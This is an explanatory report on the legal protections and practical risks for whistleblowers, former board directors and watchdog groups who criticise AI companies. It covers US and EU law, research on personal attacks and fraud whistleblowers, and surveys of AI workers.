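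Three newer bills would regulate the most advanced models: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of them would override stronger state laws. The bills' sponsors have prioritized testing and the power to block dangerous models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties in its announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which does not mention whistleblowers.

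Campaign groups have made a similar choice. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Encode, the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to the Senate setting out minimum terms for a federal law. The letter lists whistleblower protection among measures that "deserve Congress's attention" but leaves it out of the minimum terms. That priority is defensible, but an incident-reporting rule is hard to enforce if the people who know about an unreported incident are afraid to mention it.

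A fourth proposal relies on consumer protection. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announces a bill that would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which covers most American businesses.

### Directors

As a board member, Helen Toner could not have relied on SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law, even if both had covered everything she said. LawAI notes that some whistleblower laws elsewhere protect board members, but California's do not. Lawmakers wrote California's laws for people whom an employer hires, pays and can dismiss. A director, by contrast, supervises the chief executive and is removed by a vote of shareholders or other directors.

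The reason for this is that directors can demand documents, commission inquiries and vote, which most employees cannot, and that a law treating every removal as possible retaliation would make bad directors very hard to replace. The argument is much weaker for former directors, who have lost those powers and may still know things the public needs to hear.

The federal bill would probably not help them either. Its definition of a covered individual "includes" employees and contractors, so a director could argue that it covers others too. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work, and it forbids discrimination only in the terms of that work or after it ends. An unpaid director of a charity does not fit these terms well. Ilya Sutskever would have qualified in 2023, because he was OpenAI's chief scientist as well as a director.

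When directors leave a board, their duty to look after the organization mostly ends, but they can still be sued over decisions they made while serving. They must also keep protecting confidential information they learned in the role, and many sign agreements that repeat this obligation. They usually lose the right to inspect the company's records. A former director who accuses the chief executive may therefore have to defend the accusation without access to the documents behind it or permission to publish the ones they kept.

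Indemnity, a company's promise to cover a director's legal costs, offers some protection. Delaware law, which governs many American companies and OpenAI's nonprofit because they are incorporated there, lets a company pay for lawsuits that arise from someone's service as a director and requires it to pay the expenses of a director who wins. This protection continues after the director leaves the board. But a company could argue that a lawsuit over an interview arose from the interview and not from board service, and the former director would have to pay lawyers while disputing that.

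Some federal protections apply to any individual, including a former director. They include the SEC's rule against impeding reports and a 2016 trade secrets law that protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking. Witnesses have even stronger protection because California bars most lawsuits over what people say in court. Toner and Tasha McCauley therefore risked much less when they testified against Altman in 2026 than when they wrote about him in The Economist.

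### The European Union's rule for directors

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, including non-executive members. It also covers shareholders, contractors and people who no longer work for the company. Since 2 August 2026, it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Earlier reports could qualify for protection only if they concerned another area of EU law, such as product safety or privacy.

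The directive explicitly forbids retaliation that damages a person's reputation, "particularly in social media". No American whistleblower statute addresses reputational damage so directly. The director can also go to the press, but normally only after reporting to the authorities and getting no adequate response within three months, or six in some cases. The director can go straight to the press if, for example, the public is in imminent danger.

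The directive might still not have protected someone like Toner. Each member state applies it through its own law, which may not cover an American who sat on an American board. Misleading a company's directors does not in itself breach the AI Act. Retaliation must also occur in a work-related context, and it is hard to argue that this includes an investor with no role at the company insulting a former director online.

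### Outside groups and the law on silencing lawsuits

Whistleblower law does little for groups such as Encode and The Midas Project, because they have no job at the company to lose. Their main protection in California is a law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, which people file to punish or exhaust a critic. It works in stages:

1. The critic asks the court to strike the claim, normally within 60 days of receiving the lawsuit, and shows that it arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue.
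2. The exchange of evidence generally stops while the court considers the request, which saves the critic much of the expense.
3. The company must then show that its claim has at least minimal merit.
4. If it cannot, the court strikes the claim and the company pays the critic's legal fees.

This deters weak lawsuits well, but OpenAI subpoenaed the nonprofits it suspected of working for Elon Musk rather than suing them. The subpoenas were part of a case against someone else. A subpoena contains no claim against its recipient, so a court has nothing to strike, and a California appeals court held in 2008 that the law did not apply to a subpoena.

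A group that receives a subpoena in a federal case has weaker protection. The sender must take reasonable steps to avoid undue burden or expense, and a judge can punish a sender that doesn't, for example by making it pay legal fees. The Constitution also gives political groups some protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, because exposure could deter people from joining. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California extended similar protection to a campaign's private strategy messages. Encode could have cited both decisions to object to the requests for information about its funders and for its messages about SB 53. But a group without free lawyers has to pay someone to write such objections.

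### Why public figures rarely win defamation cases

A critic whom a company's allies call a liar can sue for defamation, but in the United States a public figure will usually lose. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure must prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. This means proving that the speaker knew the statement was false, or seriously doubted that it was true, and published it anyway. People who step into a public controversy count as public figures for that controversy, which would almost certainly include Toner and probably Tyler Johnston.

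The statement must also be one of fact. "Coup" and "doomer" are mostly insults or opinions, which no one can prove false in court. Someone who states the facts behind an opinion is usually safe too, because readers can judge for themselves. The anonymous poster who called Toner a liar had compared two of her public statements, so the poster would probably have had this defense.

These rules leave people like Toner with little recourse, but they also protect critics. If OpenAI had sued Johnston for linking it to the news site Acutus, it would have had to prove that he knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. Without that rule, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could threaten to bankrupt a one-person watchdog over an honest mistake.

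### A worked case: the former director and the newspaper

Suppose a former director of a private AI company in California tells a newspaper that the chief executive misled the board about whether a model had passed a safety review. The director was never an employee of the company and has not gone to any regulator. Several investors reply on social media that the director is a liar who plotted to hand the company to a rival.

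None of the American whistleblower statutes described above protects the director for giving the interview. California's laws don't apply, both because the director was not an employee and because a newspaper is not an approved recipient. The director has only partial defenses.

| What happens next | What the law offers the director |
|---|---|
| The company sues for breach of confidence. | A request to strike the suit as a SLAPP. It is strong if the director revealed nothing secret, and much weaker if there is a signed confidentiality agreement that covers what was said. |
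| The chief executive sues for defamation. | A strong defense. The chief executive is a public figure too, and would have to prove both falsehood and actual malice. |
| The company refuses to pay the director's legal bills. | Possibly a claim for indemnity, if the lawsuit arises from board service. |
| The company demands the director's messages in another lawsuit. | A right to object, or to ask a judge to narrow the demand, at the director's expense. |
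| Investors call the director a plotter. | Almost nothing, unless they allege a specific act that can be proved false. |
| Investors call the director a liar. | A defamation claim that will probably fail. |
| A conference withdraws an invitation, and another company drops a plan to offer a board seat. | Usually nothing. |

The word "liar" is the hardest to judge. A court could treat it as a factual claim, because either the chief executive gave the board false information about the review or the director invented the story. But the investors were not in the boardroom, and if they believed the chief executive's denial, they did not act with actual malice, even if the denial was false. The director would have a better case against the chief executive, who knows what was said at the meeting. The director would still need a document or another witness, and the company holds most of the documents.

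Suing is also risky for the director, because the investors were speaking on a public issue and can use the SLAPP law themselves. If the director cannot show early that the claim has some merit, the court will dismiss it and order the director to pay the investors' lawyers.

The director would have been safer going first to the SEC with evidence that the company had misled investors about the same review. The company could not have used a confidentiality agreement to block that report. Federal law also makes it a crime to retaliate against anyone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense, though the investors could still have called the director a liar.

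## What attacks on critics do to belief, to reporting and to oversight

When investors call a former director a liar, the director will rarely win in court, so the damage depends on how many people believe the investors and how many other insiders keep quiet after seeing the attack. Psychologists have tested how personal attacks change belief, and economists have traced what happened to employees who exposed corporate fraud. There is less evidence from AI companies.

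### Experiments on personal attacks

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked people to judge short scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. In one, a Dr. Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The experimenters invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that nobody would start with a firm opinion. Each participant saw twelve test claims mixed with twelve decoys. Six of the test claims appeared alone, and the other six each came with a sentence containing a different kind of criticism. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favor) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge its truth, not the researcher.

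The experimenters tested 439 college students, then repeated the experiment with 199 American adults aged 23 to 83. The table shows how many points of support a claim lost, on average, compared with the same claim presented alone.

| Criticism | What participants read about Dr. Martinez | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed data | His study had no control group. | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Fraud in this study | Investigators found that he fabricated some of its data. | 0.70 | 0.67 |
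| Fraud in an earlier study | Investigators found that he fabricated data in an older paper. | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years. | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Poor education | His university has a reputation for very low standards. | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field feel that he is sloppy. | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Alleging a conflict of interest hurt a claim about as much as pointing out a flaw in the data, though Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the data to do the most damage. Among the adults, the allegation hurt the claim more, but the difference could have been due to chance. Remarks about competence had no reliable effect in either group.

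This evidence suggests that a company can make the public doubt a critic more by talking about who pays her than by questioning how careful she is. But the sentences about competence were vague opinions, while the one about consulting fees stated a fact. A specific charge of incompetence, such as a list of the researcher's past errors, might have worked much better.

The experimenters also presented every accusation as true and gave Dr. Martinez no chance to reply. When OpenAI suggests that a critic is working for Elon Musk, readers know that OpenAI has an interest too, and the critic can respond quickly. Personal attacks may therefore have less effect in a real dispute. Other research is mixed. Barnes and colleagues cite studies in which Australians and Britons trusted privately funded scientists less, but also one by Wolters, Steel, Lach and Kloepfer in which research methods mattered much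 more than funding. They suggest that the results may differ because Wolters and colleagues asked scientists instead of the public.

### When an audience should discount an accusation

The experiments measured how much people discount a claim, not how much they should. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company has hidden a safety problem. An insider the audience trusts then accuses the company of hiding one. The audience believes this insider would make the accusation 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, so the accusation is four times as likely if it is true.

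Out of 100 such companies, 20 would have a hidden problem. The insider would accuse 16 of those 20 correctly and 16 of the other 80 wrongly. Half the accusations would be right, so an accusation should raise the audience's belief that a company has a hidden problem from 20 percent to 50 percent.

Now suppose the company's allies don't mention its safety work, but say that the insider belongs to a movement that wants to stop AI and would probably have accused the company anyway. An audience that accepts this may decide that the insider would speak up 64 percent of the time even with no problem to report. The ratio then falls from 4 to 1.25 (80 divided by 64). By that estimate, the insider would still accuse 16 companies correctly but would now accuse about 51 wrongly. Belief reaches only 24 percent, so the accusation has lost nearly all its force.

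The audience is right to discount an insider's accusation if the attack accurately shows that the insider is likely to make accusations even when nothing is wrong. This applies to an insider who has made the same charge against three employers and was mistaken about two of them, or one whom a rival pays to make accusations. But someone who worries about AI may look harder for problems and therefore find more real ones. The worry justifies a discount only to the extent that it leads to false accusations.

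Discrediting the insider, even with good reason, gives people no grounds to think the company is safer than they thought before the accusation. If the insider would accuse every company regardless of the facts, the accusation is not evidence, and belief stays at its original 20 percent. To push belief below that, the company needs evidence about the alleged problem, such as the results of the test it supposedly skipped.

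This kind of attack works less well against documents because the insider did not create them. Suppose the insider publishes an email in which a manager tells staff to skip a safety test. The audience thinks such an email would turn up at 40 percent of companies with a hidden problem and, through forgery or misunderstanding, at 2 percent of the others. The email is therefore 20 times as likely at a company with a hidden problem, and belief that this company has one rises to 83 percent. If the company persuades people that the insider left out messages that would have explained the email, they might raise the 2 percent to 8. Belief would then be 56 percent, still higher than when the audience trusted the insider but had no document. To lower it further, the company would have to discuss the email itself.

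### What happened to employees who exposed fraud

Insiders have to consider what might happen to them before they accuse an employer. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Management or the board had revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees exposed 17 percent of the rest, auditors about 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission about 7 percent.

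The researchers then examined 27 cases in which an employee was the source. Ten of these employees stayed anonymous. In 14 of the 17 cases with a named employee (82 percent), that person lost the job, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Jim Alderson, who exposed the hospital company Quorum, moved between five towns in the next ten years. George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, said that if he had it to do over again, he wouldn't.

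The cases behind the 82 percent figure are too varied for it to serve as the rate at which companies punish whistleblowers, though it is often read that way. They include Weston Smith, a HealthSouth vice president who received a 27-month sentence for his own part in the fraud, and Carl Vogel, who left as chief executive of ICG after forcing it to disclose its accounting problems and was running another company within a year. Nearly a third of the named employees had sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether they had lost their jobs for speaking up or had spoken up in revenge for losing them. The table of cases also has no comparison group of employees who kept quiet, some of whom surely lost their jobs too once the fraud was public. On the other hand, the sample leaves out people who were too frightened to report anything.

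Money seems to have encouraged reporting more than legal protection did. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. In health care, where the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds that management had not revealed, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The health care figure rests on only 17 cases, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The rewards also did not bring a large number of weak cases. In health care, 37 percent of shareholder lawsuits ended in dismissal or a small settlement, compared with 58 percent in other industries.

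Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had an effect. They had only 38 cases from after the Act, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is discouraging for laws like California's SB 53, which also forbids retaliation without offering a reward.

### How far the fraud findings apply to AI

Fraud is illegal and leaves false accounts that investigators can check, so an employee who reports it has a fair chance of being proved right. An AI safety researcher may be warning about a lawful decision that has not yet hurt anyone. The researcher could wait years to be proved right, or never be, and the government would have no recovered money to share with the researcher.

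AI researchers also have better prospects after a dismissal than a branch manager or a plant engineer, because their skills are scarce and some nonprofits will hire or fund them. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reviews six named whistleblowers at AI and large technology companies. Three of them founded organizations that still work to hold AI companies accountable. The one who fared worst, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed. AIWI chose the six from more than 70 cases, so they may not be typical.

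But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a researcher who becomes unwelcome at all of them cannot do that work anywhere else. The money at stake is also unusually large. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* cites expected payouts and American employers' general freedom to fire staff at will as reasons for AI workers to keep quiet. Some who have already sold their shares can afford to resign on principle, which few of the employees in the fraud cases could have done.

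The fraud study also measured the cost of retaliation, while much of this history concerns insults. There is less evidence that insults alone silence people. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* raises the possibility that personal attacks add to academics' fear of social penalties, but this is not one of its findings.

### Surveys of AI workers

In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42 percent mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent a fear of losing equity.

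The headline calls these safety concerns, but the question also covered capability and accuracy, so someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. An "AI worker" could also be almost anyone in a software company. Without knowing how many people answered and how the agency found them, readers can't treat 82 percent as the rate at OpenAI or Anthropic. The reasons people gave are more useful, because the fear of losing equity matches a threat OpenAI made in its exit contracts until 2024.

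For comparison, Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* found that about a third of more than 1,000 American workers feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. The firm represents employees and has an interest in the subject. The two surveys also asked different things, and a person can fear consequences in general without ever having held back in a meeting.

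Smaller studies suggest how fear discourages staff from acting on their concerns. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes doctoral research that found engineers recognized the risks of their work, but workplace culture kept them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff of leading AI companies. Many did not know, understand or trust the internal channels for raising concerns, and they expected subtle penalties more than dismissal. For example, a manager can leave someone off an important project without creating a record that a court could examine.

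In 2026 AIWI opened a survey, designed with Coventry University, for staff at six leading AI companies. Frightened employees will answer only if nobody can identify them, but anonymity makes it hard to confirm that they are employees. To check this, AIWI planned to include trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It also promised to collect no metadata, but said elsewhere on the same page that it would monitor "metadata on survey completion". That inconsistency might deter cautious employees from taking part.

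The three researchers OpenAI dismissed said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but some insiders still talk to reporters. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists. In November 2026, weeks after the dismissals, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These counts don't show how many others said nothing, and anonymity keeps readers from judging the sources.

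It may not last either. In one of AIWI's cases, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news articles containing leaks with internal messages and identify which employees had seen the information. A company has good reason to look for someone who leaks trade secrets, but the same search would find an employee who told a reporter about a skipped safety test.

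### How to interpret silence

Even a moderate increase in fear among insiders can make a safety problem much less likely to surface. Suppose ten insiders know about a real problem and each, independently, has a 20 percent chance of speaking up. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so the problem has an 89 percent chance of surfacing. If fear cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 5 percent, the problem has only a 40 percent chance of surfacing. It would then take about 44 insiders to bring that chance back to 89 percent.

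Fear also changes what the public should conclude from silence. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have a hidden problem and that nobody raises a false alarm.

| Each insider's chance of speaking | Problems that surface | Problems that stay hidden | Chance that a silent company has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | About 18 of 20 | About 2 | 2.6 percent |
| 5 percent | About 8 of 20 | About 12 | 13 percent |

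When no one at a company reports wrongdoing, an audience that began with a 20 percent suspicion can nearly drop it if staff feel free to speak, but should keep most of it if they don't. In late 2025, for example, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported no publicly known whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI since its summer review, which was reassuring only if OpenAI's staff felt free to speak.

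Employees' fear of speaking out helps a company hide a problem. But it also makes their silence weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so a company with nothing to hide has a selfish reason to protect its critics.

The arithmetic probably understates the danger, because insiders do not decide independently. They work in the same building and hear about the same dismissals. If there is a 50 percent chance that a recent firing has silenced all ten, and otherwise each has a 40 percent chance of speaking, the average is still 20 percent per person, but the problem surfaces only about half the time.

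The penalty for speaking out is the same whether an accusation is right or wrong, and it may deter careful employees more than reckless ones because they understand it better. Insiders do raise false alarms, and an executive could argue that some fear is healthy because it discourages careless accusations. That argument assumes that careless accusers are the most easily frightened.

### Directors and outside evaluators

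Boards argue in private, so there is little public evidence of whether attacks have made directors less willing to dissent. Three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats within a week, and the board that followed announced unanimous support for him four months later. Its members may have been convinced, or they may have been deterred by what happened to their predecessors. Dissent was also difficult before those attacks, if Holden Karnofsky's notes are right that OpenAI recorded his vote against its capped-profit plan as an abstention. The attacks did not stop Paul Christiano from agreeing to join the board in September 2026, when Helen Toner's treatment was well known.

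The fraud study's findings on auditors are a closer parallel for outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which also depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. Auditors exposed the fraud in 16 cases and lost the client in half of them, usually because the company replaced them. When someone else exposed the fraud, companies changed auditors about 15 percent of the time. Auditors who exposed fraud did not win noticeably more business elsewhere.

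OpenAI could drop an evaluator more easily than a listed company could go without an auditor. So far it has kept METR, inviting it back in November 2026 after METR published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack. But that is one decision by one company, made while reporters were watching, and half of the auditors who exposed a fraud also kept their clients.

### Campaign groups and legislation

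Attacks have made some groups' work harder without shutting them down. The Midas Project could not buy insurance after OpenAI's subpoenas, but it later exposed the news site Acutus. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company. AIWI continued its campaign, and Transformer later reported that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its policy, after OpenAI. The campaign may have helped persuade Anthropic to do so.

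Recent legislation offers little evidence that discrediting critics stops regulation. California enacted SB 53 a month after OpenAI demanded Encode's documents about it, and New York enacted the RAISE Act despite the campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores. California's governor did veto SB 1047, but OpenAI had opposed that bill mainly with arguments about federal law and innovation. The federal whistleblower bill has not moved since May 2025, but most bills in Congress stall. Attacks could still have weakened these laws or discouraged legislators from proposing stricter ones, and there would be no record of the bills they decided not to write.

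Critics' achievements are just as easy to exaggerate. AIWI writes in one place that Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement "influenced" SB 53, and in another that the direct link is unknown. The second statement is safer. AIWI also credits Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, with directly shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act. The European Commission had already proposed that law in December 2020, so her disclosures could not have prompted the proposal, though they may have affected the final text.

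### Critics who gained an audience

Some attacks have made the critic much better known. After Google forced out Timnit Gebru, about 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her, members of Congress questioned the company, and the paper it had tried to suppress became one of the best-known works on language models. Many more people learned of Encode from OpenAI's subpoena than from Encode's own legal brief.

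The alcohol industry had a similar experience in the 1990s. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* describes how the Portman Group, an industry body, offered five academics large fees to write anonymous critiques of a major review of alcohol policy prepared for the World Health Organization. A whistleblower revealed the offer, and researchers have cited it ever since as evidence of how the industry treats inconvenient science. The Portman Group's complaint that the review used evidence selectively might have deserved an answer if somebody had made it openly.

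These examples are memorable because the attacks failed, so they are a poor guide to how often attacks fail. An analyst who loses a contract after someone speaks privately to her employer never appears among them. Gebru already had a reputation, thousands of sympathetic colleagues and a paper that reporters could read. Encode had a copy of the subpoena to publish and lawyers who worked for free. John Sherman, whose clients Acutus contacted about his remarks on data centers, had no comparable document until Tyler Johnston found one in the site's code.
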